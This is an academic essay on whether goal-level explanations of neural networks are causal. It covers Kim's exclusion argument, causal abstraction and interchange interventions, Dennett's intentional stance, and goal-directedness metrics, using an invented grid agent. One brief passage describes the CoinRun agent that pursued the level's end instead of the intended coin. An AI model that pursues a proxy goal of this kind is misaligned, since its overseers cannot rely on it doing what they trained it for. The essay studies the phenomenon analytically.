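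Moore argues that the same is true of explanations, and that once a physical explanation is complete, a second one adds no further fact. He imagines scientists who colonise a planet and speak only of H2O, until their descendants have forgotten the word "water". A visitor who says that water makes the grass grow may find her own explanation easier to follow, but the colonists have left nothing out of theirs. Moore accepts that people may need a second explanation to understand something.

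Kim's principle also depends on counting explanations by the causal relations they report. Ausonio Marras, whose objection Moore discusses, replies that "the earthquake caused the collapse" would then be the same explanation as "the event that caused the collapse caused the collapse", although only the first is informative. McIntyre likewise argues that we explain events *as described* in some vocabulary, and that we often want explanations of the same event in several. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, finds both ways of defending Kim's method of counting implausible, but thinks a far weaker principle can replace Kim's.

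If explanations differ whenever we learn different things from them, then the weights and the goal can provide two explanations of the step to the left. But to show that there are also two causes, we need a case in which we can distinguish the higher-level state from the activations.

### A thousand patterns for one step

Suppose a middle layer of a larger grid network has 1,000 activation patterns that encode "the square is to the left" and another 1,000 that encode "the square is to the right". With no walls in the way, every pattern in the first set produces a step left, and every pattern in the second produces a step right. In one run, pattern 417 from the first set occurs and the agent steps left. We then rerun the network and replace pattern 417 just after it appears.

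| Replacement for pattern 417 | Patterns available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another "square to the left" pattern | 999 | Left every time |
| A "square to the right" pattern | 1,000 | Right every time |

Swapping one "left" pattern for another doesn't change the step, but swapping it for any "right" pattern does. If all 2,000 patterns are equally likely, identifying the exact one takes about 11 bits (11 yes-or-no answers). One of those bits, which side the square is on, determines the step, and the other ten don't affect it.

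We sorted the patterns in advance by the position of the square when they occur, not by their effects, so it is a discovery that all 1,000 patterns of one kind lead to the same step. If "square to the left" were just our label for whatever patterns yield a step left, the table would be true by definition. It would explain no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

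Even so, we have found something more like a belief than a goal. The swaps show that the agent's step depends on where the network registers the square, but an intentional explanation also needs a goal. An agent that *avoided* the square could have exactly the same 2,000 patterns and step the other way each time. If anything makes our agent a seeker, it is how later layers use the patterns. To test for a goal, we would have to change those layers, or some other activation that determines how they respond.

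The swaps also can't show that registering the square on the left is a cause *independent* of the activations. The network has to be in one of the 1,000 patterns to register it there, and whichever pattern occurs is enough to produce the step. Kim's opponents accept this, but disagree with him about whether being in one of the 1,000 patterns can still count as a cause.

### Four replies to Kim

Stephen Yablo replies that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to account for it and no more specific. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, describe his example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. When it pecks at a crimson one, we would naturally say that it pecked because the thing was red, not because it was crimson. In our case, pattern 417 is like crimson, and "one of the 1,000 patterns for a square on the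 left" is like red, which makes it the proportional cause of the step. "Some pattern or other" would be too general, because it includes those that lead to a step right.

Kim's best answer draws on what he calls causal inheritance, the principle that any causal power a higher-level property has on a given occasion must come from the physical property that realises it on that occasion. The later layers multiply the numbers in pattern 417 by their weights and add the results. "Belongs to the left set" isn't another number in that sum. On this view, proportionality helps us choose a good description of the cause but doesn't give us another cause.

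Christian List and Peter Menzies go further than Yablo and argue that in typical cases the lower-level property is not a cause. This seems too strong for a network. Patterns 417 and 418 may both yield "left" but with different scores, 2.31 and 2.47. The exact pattern is then the proportional explanation of why the score was 2.31, so which level is proportional depends on what we want to explain. Blanchard and colleagues mention another advantage of the lower level. If damage to one weight stopped 300 of the patterns from producing a step left, the generalisation about the whole set would fail, but pattern 417 might still work as before.

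In the philosopher James Woodward's account, as *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) summarises it, C is a cause of E if intervening on C in an appropriate way brings E about. The swaps look like such interventions, since changing the side on which the network registers the square changes the step.

But Kim could ask what we intervened on. We can unscrew a warning lamp's bulb and leave the motor running, but we can't make the network register the square on the right and leave pattern 417 in place. Each swap that changes the registered side also changes the pattern, so the experiment can't show that the side rather than the pattern caused the move. This doesn't favour Kim's view, because no experiment could hold the pattern fixed while changing the side. The swaps show which differences between patterns matter for the move, but not whether "cause" should mean something on which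 an effect depends in this way, or only something that produces the effect.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit try to accommodate both sides. When a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, the impact of particular molecules breaks the glass, but the water's temperature ensured that some molecules or other would hit it hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures that something will happen without itself doing any electrical work. From a program explanation, one that cites the temperature, we learn that the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed. In the same way, registering the square on the left ensures that some pattern or other will produce a step left.

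Kim can accept nearly all of this, because a program explanation always depends on a lower-level cause, and his original principle allows dependent explanations. His later view is harsher, holding that a higher-level property that does no causal work of its own is "causally relevant" in name only. A defender of program explanation might reply that calling the property causally relevant is still informative, because it tells us what would have happened if a different pattern had occurred.

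Denis Walsh rejects Kim's principle outright. In *Mechanism and purpose* (2011), he argues that a scientific explanation needs an invariance, a relation that holds as circumstances vary, and a description that makes the relation intelligible. In a mechanistic explanation, the invariance is between a mechanism and its effect. In an explanation by purpose, it is between a goal and the means to it, and the description shows how the means lead to the goal. Walsh thinks each kind of explanation is complete and neither can replace the other without loss.

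Lombrozo quotes an example of such an invariance that William James gave in 1890. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way, they press against it. Romeo moves towards Juliet too, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another route. His end stays the same while his means vary. The grid agent is like Romeo if its steps change with the position of the gap in whatever way the goal requires.

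Kim can reply to Walsh that this invariance depends on the mechanism. If we damage the right weights, the steps no longer vary as the goal requires. The explanation by purpose may be complete in Walsh's sense without being independent in Kim's. We would lose understanding without it, but Kim distinguishes his principle about what exists from a corresponding principle about what we know.

Walsh could instead reply that the two explanations explain different things, one a movement and the other why that movement suited a goal. Malcolm had considered a version of this reply, in which neurology explains movements and purposes explain actions, but he thought the two explanations would still conflict. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, judge that none of the standard versions of this reply entirely succeeds. Walsh's argument is more persuasive as a case for keeping goal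 explanations than for treating them as independent.

### What people count as a cause

Kim claimed that his exclusion argument relies on a "perfectly intuitive" understanding of causes. Blanchard and colleagues tested this in three experiments and found little support for Kim's view. In one experiment, people read about a fictional plant that gives lizards small tears in their arteries. Some read that all the plants consist of one kind of molecule, and others that there are two kinds, each of which damages the arteries in its own way. They then said whether a particular plant had caused the condition because it was that kind of plant or because of its molecules. Across the experiments, people were willing to count both the higher-level property and the lower-level one as causes, and saw no problem with an effect regularly having both. Kim might still be right, but he would need an argument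 that doesn't rely on intuition.

Lombrozo's experiments suggest that people's ideas about causes also change when they think about goals. She contrasts dependence, where the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause, with transference, where something such as a force passes from cause to effect. In her first experiment, 64 people each read one of two stories. In one, Alice throws a ball that is about to hit the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on the cord, and the music plays. The music depends on both women, but only Alice's ball transfers a force to the stereo.

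The participants rated, from 1 to 6, how appropriate it was to say that each person caused the outcome. When both women acted on purpose, the ratings for Alice and Carol did not reliably differ. When both acted by accident, Alice's rating was significantly higher than Carol's. The outcome depended on Carol to the same extent in both versions.

To test whether people give more credit to anyone who wanted the outcome, Lombrozo gave 239 people either an ordinary version of a story or one in which both women want the music but are so nervous that they lose the ball or stumble onto the cord, much like Davidson's climber. In the ordinary version, the average ratings were 4.94 for characters in Alice's role and 4.59 for those in Carol's. In the nervous version, they were 4.74 and 3.88. So wanting the outcome wasn't enough, and the goal also had to explain the action. This evidence is weaker than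 the averages suggest, because the change was reliable in only one of the two stories, the one about an order for office supplies.

In another experiment with 64 people, Alice and Carol both throw balls at the button, and Alice's arrives first. Carol's rating was low, and it was not reliably higher when she threw on purpose. So intending the outcome doesn't always raise a person's rating, even when they act on that intention.

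A final experiment, with 192 people, replaced intentions with functions. In one story, a shrimp eats one food that makes its skin reflect ultraviolet light, a second that would block this effect, and a third that blocks the second. Half of the participants also read that reflecting the light helps the shrimp control its temperature, and that it evolved to eat the first and third foods for this reason. Other participants read similar stories about furniture coatings. Participants rated the third ingredient, which only blocks the second, higher when the effect had a function, but still lower than the first.

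These findings are about how people judge causes, not what causes are, and Lombrozo didn't ask anyone about neural networks. But many units in networks play the same role as Carol. One unit can keep a second unit at zero, which stops the second from lowering the score for "left". If the first unit registers the square, the step depends on it, although it adds nothing directly to the winning score. Someone who already thinks the agent is heading for the square may readily call that unit a cause of the step, while someone following the arithmetic may count only the units that raised the score as causes. They could still agree about what any intervention on the network would do.

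## When is a goal-level account a true causal account of a network?

Suppose someone explains the grid agent's moves by saying that the network registers where the marked square is and steps towards it. This account has two variables, the position of the square and the move, while the network may have hundreds of unlabelled activations. To claim that the account describes the causes of the moves, and isn't just a good summary of them, we need a way to compare two systems that have no parts in common.

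Causal abstraction is one such way. It treats the short account as a high-level model and the network as a low-level one. Each consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others, so we can run either. We can also intervene on either, by fixing a variable and letting the rest respond. A map τ (tau) translates states of the network into values of the high-level variables, and another map ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that amounts to this:

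τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hⱼ), where j = ω(i)

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on the network. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the high-level model and run that model. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω can translate.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the map with a small hand-built network. It takes two pairs of numbers and outputs "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. For example, 7, 7, 2, 2 gets a "yes" and 7, 7, 2, 5 gets a "no". One unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. If the two numbers are equal, both activations are zero. Otherwise, exactly one is positive. The map therefore translates equal activations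 as "the first pair match" and unequal ones as "they differ". It leaves out the size of the difference, much as "the square is on the left" left out which of 1,000 patterns had occurred.

Trained networks rarely match a high-level algorithm unit by unit. When researchers trained a network on a task of this kind, they had to rotate its activations before they could match them to the high-level variables. Rotating the activations means replacing them with weighted mixtures. For example, two activations a and b might be replaced with a + b and a − b, suitably scaled. This loses no information, and it may be easy to find something in one of the mixtures that neither unit represents alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm matches the network after some permitted translation. Whether a network meets this definition depends heavily on which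 translations we permit.

### Swapping part of one run into another

Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish the calculation. Because the network itself produced the copied activations, the intervention is less artificial than setting a unit to an arbitrary number.

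We can try this on the grid agent by placing it in the middle of the top row of a grid without walls. The mark is at the left end of that row, at the right end (the top right corner) or at the bottom of the agent's column. If the agent is heading for the mark, it should step left, right or down respectively. If it is heading for the corner, it should step right every time.

Suppose a group of units in a middle layer seems to encode the position of the mark. The mark is in the corner in the base run and at the left end in the source run. We copy the group's activations from the source run into the base run. In the high-level model, this corresponds to setting "position of the square" to "left end", so "reach the square" predicts a step left. "Reach the corner" still predicts a step right, because the position of the mark makes no difference on that account.

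There are six ways to choose a base position and a different source position. With 50 swaps of each kind, we might get these invented results:

| Position of the mark in the source run | Swaps | Moves that fit "reach the square" | Moves that fit "reach the corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Left end or foot of the column | 200 | 180 | 14 |
| All | 300 | 276 (92%) | 110 (37%) |

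The last row gives the interchange intervention accuracy of each account. The accounts make different predictions only when a swap brings in a position other than the corner. If the mark is at the left end in the base run and we copy in the corner position, both accounts predict a step right. A researcher who took every source run from the training grids, where the mark is always in the corner, would score both accounts at 96%.

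We could also have told the accounts apart by moving the mark and watching the agent, but an agent that ignores the moved mark may be mistaken about where the mark is. The swap makes that explanation less likely. If we copy in the pattern that normally accompanies a mark at the left end and the agent still goes right, it probably isn't heading for where it takes the mark to be, assuming we have found the right units.

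We could raise the score from 92% to 100% by changing the account to "it heads for the square, except in these 24 cases". Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar example and point out that the simpler account may explain more even though it fits less well. It lets us say that the network *misrepresented* something in the cases that don't fit, whereas the patched account makes every error part of the algorithm. A perfect match can also be worthless because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, any circuit is an interpretation of itself.

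### When the map does the work

High scores have a worse problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complex as we like, practically any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task.

Very roughly, the problem is that the map can carry out most of the algorithm itself. If no layer loses information about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the whole grid from the activations, compute which move the algorithm requires after a given swap, and produce new activations that the later layers will turn into that move. We would then find a perfect match even if the network did little of the computation that the algorithm describes.

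The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can, and that every layer preserves all the information in the input. It also assumes that in every layer, some state leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. Finally, it assumes that the network already gives the right answers. Because of this last assumption, the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes to the corner instead of the square. If the agent does reach the square, we can match its network to any method of getting there, including one that the network doesn't seem to use at all.

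The experiments go further by including networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The high-level algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps to match this algorithm to models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and the maps got perfect matching scores on models whose weights were still random. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

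The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones such as the rotations described above. Under that restriction, the largest model comes close to a perfect match only once it is fully trained, and the score roughly follows the model's progress on the task. This seems to be what we would want from a good test. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't give a principled reason for preferring linear maps, and networks may store some information nonlinearly.

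*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead us too. A map can combine a direction in the activations that registers something with an unrelated direction that affects the output. Two units in the grid agent can illustrate this. Unit p is 1 when the mark is at the left end and −1 when it is in the corner, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the output. Unit q makes the agent step left when q is positive and right when q is negative. Here q is always −0.4, so the agent heads right wherever the mark is.

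Now suppose our map reads the sum p + q. The sum is −1.4 when the mark is in the corner and 0.6 when it is at the left end. We take the corner run as the base and replace its sum with the sum from the left-end run, keeping the difference p − q unchanged.

| | p | q | p + q | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: mark in the corner | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 | Right |
| Source: mark at the left end | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | Right |
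| Base with the sum from the source | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Left |

The agent steps left after the swap, as "reach the square" predicts, although the position of the mark never affects its moves in normal use. Here we could catch the mistake by looking at the source run, where the agent goes right even though the mark is on the left. That check won't help if the mark and the corner require the same move in all our test grids. The paper reports finding such spurious matches in pretrained language models, on grammatical agreement and on the addition of two-digit numbers. It concludes that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for an account to be true.

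### True, but not much of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality theorem but keep their permissive definition of implementation. On their view, we can use even a contrived map, at least in principle, to control the network in terms of the high-level model. But they deny that every true claim about what a network implements is a good explanation. They think people who protest that a network doesn't *really* implement some algorithm are objecting to a poor explanation rather than a false claim.

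If we cared only about one network and a fixed list of inputs, we would need little more, but we usually care about what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she has a general method for comparing pairs, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but fails, her method relied on sameness of shapes or faces, not on sameness in general.

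This suggests a more demanding test for the grid agent, in which we fit the map on some layouts and then try it on others with new walls and the mark in new squares. A map that scores 92% on the old layouts and 89% on the new ones is a better guide to how the network works than one that scores 99% and 30%. The triviality theorem doesn't guarantee that a contrived map will pass this test. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with names that weren't used in the fitting, the scores were low.

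Geiger and colleagues expect an account to generalise only if the map picks out states that are "native to how the system works". They see this as part of the case for linear maps, since later layers can easily use information in linear form. But they don't think one restriction will suit every system, and they suspect that the right one depends on how the system learns. This seems a reasonable answer to the triviality problem, but it makes the verdict on any particular account provisional, because we can always try another layout.

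### Can a mechanistic explanation mention a goal?

Some definitions of mechanistic explanation seem to exclude goals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to real entities, trace a continuous causal chain, and be falsifiable. It contrasts causal-mechanistic explanations with "telic" ones, which cite a purpose instead of a chain of events.

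"The agent went left in order to reach the square" is a telic explanation if it mentions only the purpose. But if some activations determine what the agent heads for and led to the step left, an explanation that cites them identifies a cause of that step. Such an explanation could meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirements, whether or not we call what those activations carry a goal.

They also require more than correct predictions. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. "It heads for the square" could predict every move and still fail this standard, because it leaves out how the network finds a way around walls. So a goal variable would be one part of a mechanistic explanation, which would also have to cover the steps before and after it.

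Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, addresses the same question using Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge, which lies between having a rule written down and merely behaving as the rule requires. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if its inner workings follow the pattern that the rule describes. If a network tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is, a single component, which Budding calls a causal common factor, should be involved in all its answers to differently worded questions about the tower's location. A network that had memorised the answer to each question separately could give the same answers without such a component.

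Interventions can distinguish these networks. Changing a common factor changes all the answers about the tower, whereas changing one memorised answer leaves the others unchanged. The same test can show whether the grid agent has only a collection of reflexes. If the 25 situations with a gap in the wall share a signal, altering it should redirect the agent in all of them, while altering a reflex would affect only one.

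Budding doesn't require the common factor to have a meaning of its own that we could put into words. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. She warns that interventions may affect unrelated outputs, and that the best place to change a fact may not be where the network stores it. Her account is less strict than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's because one shared component can matter even if we can't yet describe every step around it.

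### Information, command or goal

A variable that passes these tests describes part of the network's mechanism, so we can't dismiss it as loose talk. Kim's original principle doesn't rule it out, because it isn't an extra cause alongside the arithmetic. We still need a reason to call that variable a goal.

Passing the tests might show only that the variable carries information. Geiger and colleagues list three criteria for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. The units that register the mark in our invented example meet all three. When we copy in "left end" while the mark is in the corner, they misrepresent where it is, and the agent goes the wrong way. Yet these units represent the mark's location, not the goal of reaching it.

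Showing that a change to some units redirects the agent doesn't settle what those units do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. For example, briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. The effect of silencing the region therefore depends partly on how the rest of the brain reacts. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then working out what should and shouldn't change if that is correct.

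We can do that for goals if we train another agent with a lamp beside its grid. We reward the agent for reaching the mark when the lamp is on and for reaching the top right corner when it is off. Suppose the agent learns both tasks, and we then find units that redirect it when we copy their activations from another run. We want to know what the copied signal is. With the agent again in the middle of the top row, three hypotheses about it lead to different predictions. Each cell of the table gives the predicted moves for a mark at the left end of the row, at the foot of the column and in the corner, in that order.

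| What the copied signal might be | Lamp on in the base run | Lamp off in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Information: "the mark is at the left end" | Left, left, left | Right, right, right |
| Command: "step left" | Left, left, left | Left, left, left |
| Goal: "head for the mark" | Left, down, right | Left, down, right |

The information has no effect on an agent heading for the corner, and the command has the same effect everywhere. Only the goal signal makes the agent's move depend on where the mark is, even when the lamp is off. If we found units that worked like this goal signal, including in new layouts, we could learn from "it went left in order to reach the mark" which signal was in control and what the agent would have done had the mark been elsewhere.

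Our original agent has no lamp and may have no such units. If it always heads for the square, its goal could lie in how later layers use the mark's position. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that replace a rule as well as those that fix a value, so we could still test this. But a sceptic will say that "goal" is then just our name for a rule that turns positions into moves.

He can say something similar about the agent with the lamp. A thermostat's dial passes much the same test, because copying a setting of 25 degrees into a run set to 18 turns the heating on in a room at 21 and leaves it off in a room at 27. Anyone who accepts that a thermostat has a goal can accept the lamp agent's goal on the same terms. Others will want to know what more a system needs to have one. One well-known answer is that a system has goals if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever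 its inner workings.

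## Does predicting behaviour from a goal show that the goal explains it?

Someone who plays against a chess program can often guess its next move without knowing anything about its code. They only need to suppose that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then look for a good move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. We take this stance when we treat something as a rational agent and expect it to do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires.

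Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes the two strategies that Dennett contrasted with the intentional stance. From the physical stance, we work out what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. This works for anything, but it usually takes far too long. From the design stance, we rely on what the parts are for, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. The intentional stance lets us predict behaviour without physics or a diagram. If a chess program has 20 or 30 legal moves, we can rank them from wise to foolish and expect it to play one of the top four or so.

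For Dennett, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict by assigning it goals, and he has applied the idea to people, clams and thermostats. But predicting something doesn't always explain it. We can predict rain from a falling barometer, although the barometer doesn't cause the rain.

### When is a pattern real?

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett responds to the suspicion that beliefs and desires are only useful fictions. On his view, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the items. The description can be a rule that gets some items wrong, provided that the rule and a list of its exceptions are together shorter than the full list.

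In our five-by-five grid, a wall with one gap gave us 25 situations. Listing the agent's move in each takes 50 bits, two for each choice among four moves. The sentence "Step towards the gap, or up if already under it" takes nearly 400 bits at eight bits a character, so the list is shorter. If the grid were 1,000 columns wide, there would be a million situations and the list would take two million bits, but the sentence would stay the same length. If the agent broke the rule in 1% of those situations, each of the 10,000 exceptions would take about 22 bits (20 to identify the situation and two for the move). The rule and its exceptions would then take about 220,000 bits, a ninth of the length of the list.

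The larger agent's behaviour has a real pattern by Dennett's standard, but the rule that describes it doesn't involve a corner. A pattern in behaviour can therefore be real without being the pursuit of a goal.

Dennett also accepts that two people could describe the same data with different rules and different exceptions, and that there may be no deeper fact that settles which of them is right. If "it wants the square" and "it wants the corner" are about equally compact descriptions of an agent's moves, then on Dennett's view there may be nothing more to find out about which goal is operative.

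The best reason to take such patterns seriously is that they can recur in very different mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply Dennett's term to the structures linguists have found in language, which they think help us understand both brains and language models. Describing the parts of either would not capture what the two have in common. This does not settle whether goals recur in the same way.

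### Interpretationism about language models

Interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have beliefs and desires, not just a recommended strategy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge such a hypothesis by its accuracy, tractability (how easily we can derive predictions from it) and power. A powerful hypothesis makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently.

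"The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but has no predictive power, because we have no independent way to specify when an apple wants to fall. "She wants coffee" is much more useful, because we can predict that she will stop wanting it after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to make that prediction.

People can also be wrong about which explanation is good. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, an early chatbot, might conclude that it had beliefs. But according to Lederman and Mahowald, the hypothesis that ELIZA works like a lookup table is more accurate and predicts ELIZA's mistakes. Interpretationists therefore deny that ELIZA has beliefs.

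If we tell a modern language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We could correctly explain this in terms of the model's training data and weights, but it is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it may still help us predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If it answered every question inconsistently, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have some evidence that language models have beliefs and desires, but they don't argue that interpretationism is true.

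Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply interpretationism to actions as well as answers. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, seem to fit this description because they break a task into parts, test their code and change their plans when something fails. However, small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a language model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

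Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads it to say different things in different conversations. They leave the matter open. The second reply risks being empty, since nearly any output would please some user. Saying that the model wants to please explains its behaviour no better than saying that an apple wants to fall explains why it falls, unless we can say in advance what would please this particular user and find that the model does it.

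### Does interpretationism meet the demand for causes?

Interpretationists have an answer to the complaint that goals are empty explanations. Davidson thought solubility explains little because it can be tested in only one way, whereas a powerful hypothesis about someone's desires can be tested in many. Such a hypothesis also has implications for what the person or system would have done in other circumstances.

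Predicting behaviour is less good at distinguishing the goal that produced a behaviour from one that the behaviour merely served. When the grid network had signals about both the square and the corner, its behaviour after the mark moved suggested that it had been aiming for the corner, although the signal about the square had contributed more to the original step. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism doesn't require any particular inner state to correspond to a belief or an intention. An interpretationist who relies on behaviour alone must therefore say either that the agent was aiming for the corner or that there is no further fact about which goal produced the step. Both answers reject the demand that an explanation identify the goal that caused the behaviour.

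An interpretationist can also accept that reasons cause actions. Davidson, one of the interpretationists Lederman and Mahowald cite, held this view. The two positions can be combined if interpretation determines which desires Amelie has and causation determines which of them led her to go to Chicago. For a network, this would still mean looking inside to find which of its goals caused the behaviour.

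Another difficulty is that Lederman and Mahowald allow that how well a hypothesis explains behaviour can depend on the alternatives. Suppose researchers discover that the grid agent only compares its own column with the gap's. This explanation is as easy to use as the goal explanation, and more accurate if the agent fails around walls of other shapes. By the reasoning about ELIZA, the agent never had the goal of reaching the corner, even if that goal had predicted its moves well until then. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect this problem with language models, because they doubt that research on the models' internals will yield equally tractable explanations. They may be right about a model's behaviour as a whole but wrong about particular behaviours.

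### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is optimising some utility function U than by guessing at random. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes.)

To suppose that a system is optimising U doesn't tell us how good it is at doing so. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider a whole family of imaginary agents, one for each level of success that is possible with U. Each is as random as it can be while achieving that level of success. The score for a single decision uses whichever member of the family best predicts the real system:

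MEG(U) = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | S) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is the decision, S is what the system observes, n is the number of options, and π′ is an imaginary agent's probability of making that decision. E is the average over the choices the real system makes. If there are several decisions, we add their terms.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and heads for it 90% of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts the mouse also heads for the cheese 90% of the time. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or −0.325, while random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.693. The score is the difference, 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores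 zero.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because the position of the cheese predicts its choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling every utility does not change the score, and the score is always zero for outcomes the system cannot affect.

One of their experiments shows that a goal can score well without explaining the behaviour. They took a small simulated grid with a cliff and calculated the best policy for reaching a goal region of one, two, three or four squares. As the region got bigger, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of optimisation. When they searched for a utility function that predicted the behaviour better, the score stayed high, because the policy looked strongly directed at only the nearest squares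 of the region. This narrower goal predicted the behaviour better than reaching the whole region, which was the goal they had used to calculate the policy.

### Running past the coin

The agent that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' experiment was playing CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through each level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "it is trying to get the coin" predicted the agent's behaviour as well as "it is trying to get to the end".

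To see how the score handles such a case, suppose the game offers only one choice, running left or right, and an agent always runs right. We can then calculate its score on sets of levels that have the coin in different places.

| Levels with the coin on the right | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "run right" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |

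If 90% of the levels have the coin on the right, this agent gets the same score for "get the coin" as our mouse got for "get the cheese". But the mouse goes for the cheese and sometimes errs, while the agent ignores the coin. In the bottom row, the agent even seems to avoid it. We can't tell from a single score whether an agent is pursuing a goal or matching it by coincidence, so it is better to compare scores for rival goals in levels where those goals require different moves.

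Even this comparison does not distinguish the goal of running right from the goal of running to the wall at the end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They suggest that true goals might be those that keep predicting behaviour well when circumstances change, but leave this to future work. They also warn that any system whose choices are not random gets the highest possible score for the goal of making exactly those choices. Scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would therefore be uninformative.

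### Would it have acted differently?

A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to block it, and wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against accounts that consider only what a system actually does, including one based on how much a goal compresses a description of the system's behaviour. On the paper's own account, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects.

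"Discovering Agents" describes a mouse standing on ice between two squares. Three times out of four it goes the way it chooses, and otherwise it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it chooses left, its chance is 30%. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, those chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will start choosing left, but a mouse that just likes going right will keep choosing right.

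This resembles Sehon's requirement that an agent would have used other means if its goal had required them, and it is a better test for a cause than predictive success. If the mouse switches, we know that the consequences of its choice affect what it chooses. But most trained networks fail the test. If we rewired the grid agent's controls so that "left" moved it right, it would keep walking the wrong way, because its weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is not, in general, an agent, although it is part of one if we include the training process, which would have produced a different policy if the controls had been different. They say the same of a thermostat and its designers.

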